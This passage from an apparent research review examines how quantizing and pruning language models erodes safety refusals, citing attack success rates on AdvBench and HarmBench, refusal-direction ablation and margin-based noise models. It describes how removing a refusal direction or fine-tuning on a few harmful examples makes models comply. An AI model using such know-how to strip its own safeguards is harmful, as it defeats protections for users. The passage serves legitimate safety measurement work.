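These results show cancellation between prompts. They would show cancellation between harm categories only if the lost refusals were concentrated in certain categories, which can't be checked from the published tables. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report one figure for all of AdvBench, which mixes cybercrime, discrimination, misinformation, threats and other harms, and one for all of HarmBench.

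### Larger losses that an average would reveal

The most dramatic result in the same study is for Qwen-2.5-7B, which lost 90.3% of its refusals on AdvBench at 4 bits. Its overall refusal rate fell from 99% to 10%, so the loss was also visible in the average. It is also unclear what the 4-bit model was writing. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, which normally means that a model no longer produces language. WildGuard labelled 97.2% of its replies to harmless questions as refusals, yet labelled most of its replies to harmful ones as compliance. The people who checked the labels had instructions to count gibberish as refusal, but they still found a loss of 90.5%. These results are hard to reconcile, and they are weak evidence of how a working 4-bit model behaves.

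In a smaller test that is more relevant to people who run models, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou served the same Qwen model with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and stored the attention values in each of two 8-bit floating-point formats. The original model refused 99 of 100 AdvBench prompts. It lost 30 of those refusals with one format, which uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision, and 7 with the other. Simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced values had lost only 0.2% of refusals on the full set, so the effects of two 8-bit settings can differ greatly. Here too, a tester would have noticed the loss from the overall refusal rate, which fell to 69% with the worse format.

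### Three groups of prompts

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou also wrote 63 prompts and reported the results in three groups: 19 plain harmful requests, 21 attempts to obtain private information, and 23 jailbreaks. The plain requests cover explosives, malware, violence, financial crime and self-harm, so cyber and self-harm are in the same group.

The table gives the number of refusals lost at 4 bits, worked out from the published percentages. It leaves out the damaged Qwen-2.5-7B.

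| Model | Plain requests | Privacy | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 13 | 3 of 17 | 3 of 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 18 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 19 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 17 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1 of 17 | 0 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5 of 18 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 13 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1 of 16 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3 of 10 | 1 of 16 | 2 of 6 |
| **Total** | **11 of 111 (10%)** | **14 of 117 (12%)** | **19 of 77 (25%)** |

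Refusals of jailbreaks seem to be the most fragile, which makes sense if the original model only just refused them. But the groups differ by style of attack, and the same harm can appear in both the first and third groups. The counts are also small. Mistral's 3 of 8 has a 95% interval from 14% to 69%, and all seven models answered the same 63 prompts, so the totals are less reliable than they look.

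The table also leaves out Mistral-Small-24B, because its jailbreak column appears to report the share of all jailbreaks that succeeded, rather than the share of refusals lost. The column lists 47.8% at 8 bits, which is exactly the share of jailbreaks the original model failed to refuse, so the refusal rate probably did not change.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou conclude that Qwen-2.5-72B's refusals to reveal private information are more fragile than its refusals of plain harmful requests, but too few refusals changed to support a claim about categories. At 4 bits, 17.6% of the privacy refusals changed, compared with 5.3% of the others, which is about three prompts compared with one. At 3 bits, where damage should be greater, no privacy refusals changed and two of the others did.

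### A level balanced score after pruning

Dhoka and colleagues removed layers from four models with between 1.2 and 1.7 billion weights. They measured how similar each layer's output was to its input, reasoning that a layer that changes its input little can be removed. They removed two of 16 layers from each of Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

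The refusal test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. An automated judge counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained any of 27 refusal phrases. One of the researchers labelled 240 replies without seeing the judge's results, and the labels matched for 92% of them. The judge missed about 12% of real refusals, so it slightly undercounts them.

The original models refused between 66% and 97% of the harmful prompts, and the pruned models between 29% and 51%. Dhoka and colleagues didn't break this loss down by type of harm or check whether the replies were harmful when the models didn't refuse. Some probably weren't, because pruning cost all four models nearly all their ability to solve maths problems or call software tools.

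Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models, and an average hid a large loss that followed. Their balanced score is the average of the two halves of the safety test, which are the first two columns of figures below. In one experiment, a program divided the retraining data among several skills, and for Qwen it assigned none to safety.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts | Balanced score |
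|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| Pruned, then retrained without safety data | 50% | 94% | 72% |

The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 47 points, but the balanced score fell by only one. The original model refused about half of the harmless questions, so the retrained model could offset the lost refusals by answering more of them. Dhoka and colleagues note that the balanced score hides this shift and recommend reporting both rates. This is the largest drop in refusals hidden by a nearly unchanged safety score in any of the four studies. However, the score only separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it doesn't show whether cyber refusals fell more than others.

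### Repairs measured on the whole test set

A repair could restore the average refusal rate and still leave one category damaged, for example if the repair data contained many requests about fraud but few about self-harm. Chen and colleagues developed the most detailed repair in these studies and reported how much it restores overall.

They first measured how quantization affected the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, using attack success on AdvBench. Three of their four quantization methods also train the model on a small dataset. Even with harmless training data, attack success for the 4-bit Llama versions rose from 0.3% to between 16.9% and 42.3%. With ten harmful examples in the training data, it reached 85.3%.

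Chen and colleagues tested the fourth method, AWQ, while varying the settings that control randomness in a model's replies, which makes attacks more likely to succeed. The summary table lists a 42.4% attack success rate for Llama with AWQ. The original model's rate was 25.1% under the same settings, so comparing 42.4% with the original's 0.3% under other settings would greatly exaggerate the effect of quantization. Across the six settings tested, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama's attack success rate by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points and Gemma's by 5.7 to 7.5.

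The repair, Q-resafe, uses the original as a teacher. For each training prompt, the original and the build both write a reply, and the method treats the original's reply as the better one. It then trains the build with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. Write *a* for the original's reply, *b* for the build's, *p* for the probability that the repaired build gives to a reply and *p*₀ for the probability before the repair. The training minimises

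loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log( *p*(*a*) / *p*₀(*a*) ) − log( *p*(*b*) / *p*₀(*b*) ) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *β* is a constant. If the repair doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*, the part in square brackets rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.4, and the loss falls.

Q-resafe changes only the weights that matter most for safety, to avoid harming the compressed model's other abilities. It scores the weights with SNIP, the older method that Al Hakim and colleagues compared with their own. SNIP multiplies each weight's value by the model's sensitivity to small changes in it. Q-resafe then updates the highest-scoring share of weights, and repeats the scoring during training.

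| Share of weights updated | Attack success, 4-bit Llama | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| All | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The recovery is impressive, but these are averages over AdvBench. An attack success rate of 1.8% means that about nine of the 520 attacks succeeded. If all nine fell in a category of 40 prompts, the rate there would be 23%. The average does limit how high the rate could be in a larger category, such as at most 9% in one with 100 prompts.

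The training objective pushes the compressed model towards the original's replies on whatever prompts the training set contains, and nothing in it balances one harm against another. For the results in the table, the training set was UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so the recovery of refusals had to carry over from harmless prompts to harmful ones. It clearly did so on average, but a single attack success rate can't show whether it carried over equally well to malware and self-harm.

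Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou also report the results of their repairs for whole test sets. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they kept the attention values of the first two layers at 16 bits, which cut the share of lost refusals on AdvBench from 90.3% to 1.9%. For Mistral-7B, they gave each group of 64 values its own scale, and the share fell from 15.2% to 7.3%. The repaired Mistral build still fulfilled about 24 requests that the original refused. These requests could be spread across harm categories or mostly fall into one.

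### Replies that researchers could sort by harm

Some of the missing category scores could be calculated without new experiments. Kharinaev and colleagues have released the linguists' labels for 4,268 replies, including those from the QUIK build of Llama whose average was level with the original model's. All the prompts come from XSafety, so another researcher could match each prompt to its scenario and compare the two models scenario by scenario.

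Dhoka and colleagues have published the result for every prompt in every run, so readers could sort the 100 harmful prompts by harm category. Ten categories would have only about ten prompts each, which is enough to detect a collapse in refusals but not a moderate loss.

HarmBench's prompts already have labels for type of harm, including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, so Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou would only need to regroup the models' replies to those 320 prompts. AdvBench has no such labels, so someone would first have to categorize its 520 requests, ideally without seeing how the models replied. The 4-bit Mixtral build would be the best place to start. Its refusal rate on AdvBench was unchanged, but it newly fulfilled 40 requests, enough to show whether the losses cluster in one kind of harm.

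## Evidence from inside the model on why categories may differ

The 40 refusals that the 4-bit Mixtral build lost could be spread across many harm categories or concentrated in one. Research on how models refuse gives some idea of which to expect. If a model refuses everything through one shared mechanism, damaging it should weaken refusals in all categories together. If categories rely on partly separate features, or if the model refuses some of them only narrowly, the losses should be uneven.

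Some of the evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change one part of a model and see whether its behaviour changes. The rest is correlational, so it shows only that two measurements rise and fall together.

### One refusal direction, before and after compression

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in these numbers. To find it, a researcher subtracts the average activations over many harmless prompts from the average over many harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

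In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the same refusal direction in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They quantized each model with AWQ and with an 8-bit method, and pruned half the weights with Wanda or by magnitude. In every compressed model, a single direction still controlled refusal when they removed or added it, which shows that compression left the basic mechanism in place.

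The best direction came from the same layer and token position as before compression in all four quantized builds, but in only one of the five pruned ones. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili also found that the direction in the quantized builds was almost parallel to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means exactly parallel).

Chhabra and Khalili link a changed direction to a loss of safety, but this evidence is correlational and weak. In one pruned Llama 3, the direction's position did not change, but jailbreaks that add a hostile string of text to the prompt succeeded 13% of the time, up from 1%. In the other pruned Llama 3, the position did change, and the same attacks succeeded only 4% of the time. Part of that change may be an error, because their table lists two different starting positions for the same original Llama 3.

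Even if the refusal direction survives, individual prompts may activate it less strongly. Kaya measured this in 4-bit builds of two small models. In Qwen2.5-3B, activation along the refusal direction fell by 0.80 in the test where the reply begins with compliant words, and the build complied more often. Activation fell further on ordinary jailbreaks, by 1.42, but compliance did not change significantly. Across 15 builds of this model, some with artificially disturbed weights, the change in activation did not correlate significantly with the change in compliance. Llama-3.2-3B showed the expected correlation across 14 builds, but it was barely significant (p = 0.047).

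This measurement therefore predicts the overall refusal rate poorly. It is even less suited to predicting a loss in one category, because the direction is an average over many kinds of harmful prompt. If a build stopped recognising self-harm requests, the average might barely change.

### Weights that different harms share

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from what a model does after it fails to refuse. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a version of SNIP, the scoring method in Q-resafe, to find the weights that contributed most to a set of harmful replies. They then deleted these weights, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

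Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful output under several jailbreaks and left most other abilities intact. Deleting random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms depend on the same weights. They selected weights using prompts from one harm category, deleted those weights, and measured the effect on another category. They excluded prompts that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when comparing malware and privacy. Deleting the weights selected with malware prompts also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

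Orgad and colleagues intervened on the model by deleting weights, and the result shows that these harms share weights. However, those weights help the model write harmful text rather than refuse to write it. If rounding damaged them, the build would produce less harmful text, so such damage can't explain why a build fulfils more harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues also chose which weights to delete, whereas rounding changes nearly every weight slightly.

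The results also show that damage to shared weights can have uneven side effects. The pruned models became more cautious in general and refused more harmless questions, for example about financial advice.

### Features for one harm and features for all

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studies refusal in uncompressed versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers can often match a feature to a concept, such as violence or drugs.

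Yeo and colleagues identified the 20 features that contributed most to refusal in each of seven harm categories. In Gemma, 7 features were in the top 20 for all seven categories, and in Llama, 10 were. The other features were in the top 20 for only some categories.

They then suppressed one group of features at a time while holding the other group at its original values. Suppressing the common features made the models fulfil far more harmful requests in every category. Suppressing a category's own features had less effect, even within that category, and very little effect in Llama.

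Yeo and colleagues suggest that features for a particular kind of harm respond to a request and then activate general refusal features. To test this, they suppressed the harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features. The suppression rate was 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features.

If this account is right, both hypotheses are partly true. Damage to the general refusal features would weaken refusals in every category, while damage to the drug features would mainly affect requests about drugs. The general loss seems more likely, because the general features had the larger effect in the experiments.

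But the choice of categories favoured that result. Yeo and colleagues started with eleven categories and kept the seven in which the original models refused more than 80% of the time. A tester would most want to know whether separate features matter in the excluded categories, where refusals were weaker.

The balance between shared and separate features may also depend on how developers trained the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared nine sets of 80 training examples, in which the number of different first words used in refusals ranged from 1 to 16. When the first words were more varied, refusal was spread over more directions, and removing a single direction tended to have less effect. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, similarly conclude that post-training determines how concentrated refusal is. A result from Llama may therefore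 not apply to Mistral.

### How one mechanism can produce uneven losses

Losses can differ between categories even if the model uses the same refusal mechanism for all of them. Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The margin is the score minus the threshold. A request for ransomware might have a margin of 0.3 and a request for a bomb recipe a margin of 2.0. If compression lowers both scores by 0.5, the margins become −0.2 and 1.5. The compressed model now writes the ransomware but still refuses the bomb recipe.

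Rounding affects different prompts by different amounts, so Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou model its effect on the margin as random noise. If the noise averages zero and has standard deviation *s*, a refusal with margin *m* breaks with probability

Φ(−*m* / *s*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 15.9% for a margin of one standard deviation, 2.3% for two and 0.1% for three. This is an assumption about how rounding behaves, not a measurement.

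The formula also shows why a category's refusal rate poorly predicts its future losses. The three invented categories below each have 100 prompts and *s* = 1.

| Category | Margins in the original | Refused by original | Expected losses | Expected gains | Refused by build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | All +3 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 99.9 |
| Cyber | All +1 | 100 | 15.9 | 0 | 84.1 |
| Self-harm | Half +1, half −1 | 50 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 50 |

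The original model refuses every weapons and cyber request, so its refusal rates don't show that cyber is much more fragile. Self-harm has the lowest refusal rate, but that rate doesn't fall overall, because the noise turns as many fulfilled requests into refusals as refusals into fulfilled requests. A category is most at risk when the original model refuses almost all of its requests, but only by a narrow margin.

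### Do narrow margins predict which answers change?

In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama tested sixteen language models. Kaya summarises their finding as a shrinking of margins rather than added random noise, with different effects on different kinds of decision. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula:

new margin ≈ *c* × old margin + *b*

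where *c* is usually below 1. Shrinking alone can't change an answer, because multiplying a positive margin by a positive number leaves it positive. But it brings refusals closer to the threshold, and a negative *b* can then push the weakest ones over. With *c* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.3, the ransomware margin of 0.3 becomes −0.06, while the bomb recipe's margin of 2.0 becomes 1.3.

Several studies of decisions other than refusals found that compression most often changes answers with narrow margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested a small model that picks an answer in a single pass instead of writing text. In random pairs of one changed and one unchanged answer, the changed answer had the narrower original margin 72% to 99% of the time, depending on the compression method. Margins were below 1 for 4% of the items in the model's own family of tasks and 59% of those in public test sets. This difference largely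 explained why the same compression changed more answers on the public sets. Harm categories could differ in the same way, though the study did not look at refusals.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score replies to determine which of two is better. In each of 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the decisions that quantization changed had been within two noise units of a tie. Three chat models followed the same pattern less precisely. In these models, 33%, 55% and 90% of decisions were this close to a tie, and 6.4%, 8.0% and 37.6% changed, respectively.

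Hua and colleagues found that uncertain answers on bias tests were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) reports a retraining intervention that supported a causal link between uncertainty and these changes.

The most direct evidence on refusal comes from Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared real 4-bit rounding with random noise. Kaya reports that the refusals that broke were the weakest ones in the original model, as the margin account predicts, but more answers changed than the noise model predicted. A similar noise model predicted too many changes in the reward models, so the simple formula gives at best a rough estimate.

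Narrow margins are much better for predicting whether a decision will change than which way it will change. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 4-bit rounding changed 190 decisions by Qwen2.5-7B, 94 in one direction and 96 in the other, and accuracy moved by 0.07 points. In a harm category with many narrow margins, many decisions could change without the category's safety score falling.

### What the original's own failures reveal

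A tester might be able to use the original model's failures as a rough substitute for margins. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) supports this idea for agents (models that call software tools). When quantized agents used the wrong tool name, they mostly repeated the originals' mistakes. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.97, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

The baseline failure rate was less useful when it was close to zero. Quantization raised one Qwen model's failure rate by 0.95 percentage points from 0.26%, but raised another's by only 0.09 points from 0.38%. The same problem arises in a category where the original model refuses nearly everything, because a failure rate near zero doesn't show whether the margins behind those refusals are wide or narrow.

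Uncompressed models fulfil a fair number of harmful requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 16 models the same 200 prompts from 14 harm categories. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%. The set had 10 core prompts per category and 60 more in total, so the rate for any one category depends on few distinct prompts. A low refusal rate could reflect several borderline prompts rather than a model's general weakness on that type of harm.

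### Why rounding damages some inputs more

Besides the margin, the size of the disturbance matters, and it also varies between inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 10,000 web documents, using four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights and several 3-bit and 4-bit quantization methods. It defined a document's error as the drop in the average log-probability the model gives its tokens.

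Different methods tended to damage the same documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, the average correlation between their errors was 0.82. Chang and colleagues also compared the worst-affected tenth of documents under two methods. About half of the documents on at least one list were on both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

They trace the damage to normalization. Before a layer uses a token's activations, the model divides them by their typical size and multiplies each by a learned weight. These weights tend to be small where activations are often extreme. In an invented example with learned weights of (0.1, 1, 1, 1), the activations (10, 1, 1, 1) have a typical size of about 5 and become roughly (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The activations (1, 1, 1, 1) have a typical size of 1 and become (0.1, 1, 1, 1).

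The set that started smaller is now larger. If rounding changes each weight in the next layer by 0.05, the output can change by up to 0.04 for the first set and 0.155 for the second. These differences accumulate over many layers.

The correlations fit this explanation. In 3-bit builds, documents with larger activations in the original model's last layer tended to have smaller errors after quantization, with correlations averaging between −0.66 and −0.80 depending on the model. An intervention also showed that damage to the outputs of the MLP gates, one set of intermediate values, matters. When Chang and colleagues replaced these outputs in the quantized model with the original's, the model predicted the text much better.

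Rounding might disturb cyber prompts more than other prompts if they produced smaller activations, but the worst-affected documents covered diverse topics, which gives little reason to expect one harm category to stand out. Rare material was also affected less than common material, whereas Hooker and colleagues linked losses to rarity in image classifiers. These results come from predicting web text and from a quiz about well-known and obscure subjects, so they may not hold for refusals.

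A large error also needn't make a model more willing to comply, and two methods that strongly disturb the same inputs can change the model's answers in different ways. Kaya found that the default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 10.3 percentage points less often than the original, while an AWQ build of the same model showed no significant shift.

### The text used to guide compression

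Methods such as Wanda and AWQ use sample text to determine which weights matter, so the choice of text could make some categories more fragile. Ferrara argues that this happens with bias, because the usual sample text measures general ability and does not lead the method to protect weights that prevent stereotypes.

Chhabra and Khalili pruned each model twice with the same method, first using ordinary instructions as the sample text and then using harmful requests that Llama 2 had refused. The table gives the success rate of attacks that add a hostile string to the prompt.

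| Model | Original | Pruned using refusals | Pruned using ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 4% | 13% |

The refusal examples prevented much of the loss. They came from the same collection as the 100 test prompts, AdvBench, so the protection might be weaker for less similar requests. The choice of examples could also cause a loss in one category. If the sample text contained refusals of requests about fraud but none about self-harm, the method might preserve the weights used to refuse the first kind and damage those used to refuse the second. Chhabra and Khalili did not divide their sample text by harm category, so this is a guess, but their experiment would be easy to adapt to test it.

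### Can any of this predict which category will lose?

None of these measurements has yet predicted which harm category a compressed model will stop refusing. The evidence for shared refusal features makes a general loss of refusal more plausible than one confined to cyber or self-harm, but differences in margin between categories could still make that loss very uneven.

The most promising predictor is the share of narrow refusals in each category, which a tester can measure on the original model before compression. A researcher could test it by ranking the categories by this share and checking whether the highest-ranked ones lose the most refusals in several builds. Stronger evidence would come from training the original to refuse cyber requests more firmly, compressing the versions from before and after that training, and checking whether the cyber losses shrink.

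Even a successful predictor of this kind would only identify fragile categories. Whether a particular build refuses more or less often in those categories also depends on its rounding errors, which testers can't determine from the original model. For now, testers could use the margins to decide which categories need more test prompts, but they would still have to run those prompts on the build.

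## Telling a category loss from noise

A category's scores on the original and compressed models will rarely match exactly, and most of these differences may be noise. Compression changes many answers in both directions, a category with few prompts can swing widely by chance, and if a tester checks twelve categories, one will always look worst, even if only by chance.

### Answers that change while accuracy holds

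In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with compressed copies on seven ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Six quantization schemes changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, and usually by less than 1, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The flips nearly cancel out, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the narrower margins of wrong answers, which make them easier to change. In one 4-bit copy of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the original's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

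Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a sign of damage because some compressed models with nearly the original accuracy did worse in free conversation. They acknowledge that flips are only a warning and may not matter in use.

Flips also mean that any small group of prompts will show a gain or a loss. Suppose 18% of the labels change, as Kaya found in one 4-bit model, and each change is equally likely to go either way. The shift in a category of *n* prompts then has a standard deviation of √(0.18 / *n*), or 6.7 percentage points for 40 prompts. The lowest of twelve random draws is on average 1.63 standard deviations below the mean, so a build with no real loss would still show a loss of about 11 points, on average, in the worst of twelve such categories.

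A score from very few prompts is imprecise even for one model. If a model refuses 9 of 10 requests, the 95% interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 60% to 98%.

### How much changes without compression

Some labels change even when the weights stay the same. Chat models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights each. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures.

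The judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 replies. This overstates how often labels change between two runs, because one unusual reply in 20 is enough for a request to count. When Larsen counted partial compliance as full compliance, the average fell from 24.9% to 17.8%.

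At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, but labels still varied for 5–12% of the requests. Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change a reply, and the judge can also label identical replies differently. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests.

Larsen also used keywords to sort the requests by type of harm. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. This was true of 89% of the 112 copyright requests, 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Refusals about self-harm may be firmer than those about hacking, but 15 requests are too few to establish this. The true share of unstable self-harm requests could still be as high as 22%.

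*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures, with six judge models labelling about 322,000 replies. The results mostly support the sceptic. Attack success stayed level or fell at 4 bits in seven of the nine models. High temperature changed up to 53.0% of individual decisions, even where average attack success moved only modestly. Combining quantization with high temperature generally did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

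The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before compression, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0% at 4 bits. With about 2,000 replies per configuration, chance can't explain a rise that large. The flat results in the other models make a general weakening of refusals unlikely, but they are averages over all prompts and aren't broken down by category.

Changes in software can also alter answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this in two models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Restarting the server, switching to another program for running the model, changing the number of requests processed together, and switching low-level code each altered at most 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Quantization to 8 bits altered 0.88–2.12%, and quantization to 4 bits altered 3.50–5.79%. The 4-bit effects were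 therefore well above the background from software changes, but some 8-bit effects were not.

On all 31,275 questions, the larger model's Q4_K_M build differed from the original by a net six right answers, even though 436 decisions got worse. These models do not write replies or refuse requests, so the percentages may not carry over to chat models.

Kaya ran the same 16-bit weights in two programs and compared the written replies. The rates of harmful compliance differed by 2.5 points in one model and 0.8 in another, and neither difference was significant. This makes it less likely that numerical differences between programs caused the large refusal losses in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, though differences in how the programs formatted the prompts could still have caused them.

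### An 8-bit control and two 4-bit shifts

Kaya compared each 4-bit build with an 8-bit control to separate real shifts from noise. The study covers three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. Kaya set out the main tests before collecting their data.

The main test used 562 harmful requests. For each one, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 7–35% of their replies, depending on the model, matched the original's word for word. The judge's label changed for 3.0–10.1% of the requests, but the rate of harmful replies shifted by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and none of these shifts was significant. Rerunning the original weights on a sample of requests gave identical text in the two models checked, so the changed labels came from the rounding.

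A tenth of the labels can change without a detectable shift in the rate, as happened in the 8-bit control, so churn of this size does not by itself show that compression has damaged the model's safety. Kaya therefore reports churn only as context, whereas Dutta and colleagues propose it as a measure of damage. The shift matters more for a release decision, because if a build loses as many refusals as it gains, a new harmful request of the same kind is no more likely to succeed than before.

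Churn was roughly twice as high at 4 bits (18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%), and the rate also changed in two cases. The table shows the change in harmful compliance as scored by the judge, so a positive figure means a less safe model. The second test used 400 jailbreaks and let the model begin its own reply.

| Test of the 4-bit build | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant start supplied | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
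| Model begins its own reply | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the two figures in bold are significant after correction. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it doesn't seem to have become better at recognising harm.

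When Kaya labelled replies by hand without knowing which model wrote them, the shift for Qwen2.5-3B was +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Its direction is much better established than its size. Kaya read all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had labelled differently. Only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful in 34 pairs, and only the original model's was in 9. The net difference of 25 pairs contributes 4.4 points to the shift.

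The other 15 points come from 50 pairs, sampled from those in which the judge gave both replies the same label. Half of the sample represented 393 requests, so each of those 25 pairs counted for about 16 requests, or 2.8 percentage points. Most of the estimate therefore depends on a handful of labels.

The study also shows that first estimates can be too large. On an initial set of 200 jailbreaks, the shift was −14.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and +10.0 for Qwen3-4B. On the 400 new jailbreaks, the shifts shrank to −10.3 and +3.8, and the Qwen3-4B shift was no longer significant after correction. Results that stand out in a first test tend to shrink in a second because chance often contributed to their size. A tester who finds one bad category among twelve should expect its loss to shrink too, and should test that category on newly written prompts before trusting the size of the loss.

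Kaya's study shows that 4-bit rounding can shift a model's overall compliance in either direction. It did not test harm categories, so it can't show whether the extra harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B were mostly about cyber, self-harm or something else.

### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled rounding errors

A shift too large to be chance could still be an accident of how the weights were rounded. Kaya tested this by making 16-bit models with artificial errors. In some models, Kaya reversed, halved or doubled the rounding error in every weight that 4-bit quantization changes. In the example at the start of this report, a weight of 0.12 became 0.10, an error of −0.02. Reversing that error gives 0.14, halving it gives 0.11, and doubling it gives 0.08. In other models, Kaya shuffled the errors within small groups of weights or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size.

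| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, start supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, own start |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The real error closely reproduces both shifts, and adding more of it has a larger effect. Reversing it moves both models in the opposite direction, although neither reversed result is significant by itself. The effects of the six shuffled and random versions average close to zero in both models. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, not just on their size.

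The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B. Its three shuffled versions shift by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Six artificial versions also give only a rough estimate of the usual effect of errors this size.

These results separate two things that a sceptic might call noise. One is the error from testing too few prompts, which shrinks as the tester adds more. The other is the arbitrary effect of one set of rounding errors, which does not shrink with more prompts and is the same for everyone who downloads the build. Some of the artificial versions of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by 6 or 7 points, with intervals that excluded zero, so arbitrary rounding errors can cause a real shift.

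A result for one build may therefore not hold for another. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by a similar amount, +4.8 points, but did not significantly shift Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model, although it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of their labels.

### Testing whether a shift is real

Kaya used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts whose labels changed. If the build is neither safer nor less safe than the original, each changed label is equally likely to be a lost refusal or a gained one, like a coin toss. With *b* lost and *c* gained refusals, the p-value is

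p = 2 × the probability of at most min(*b*, *c*) heads in *b* + *c* tosses

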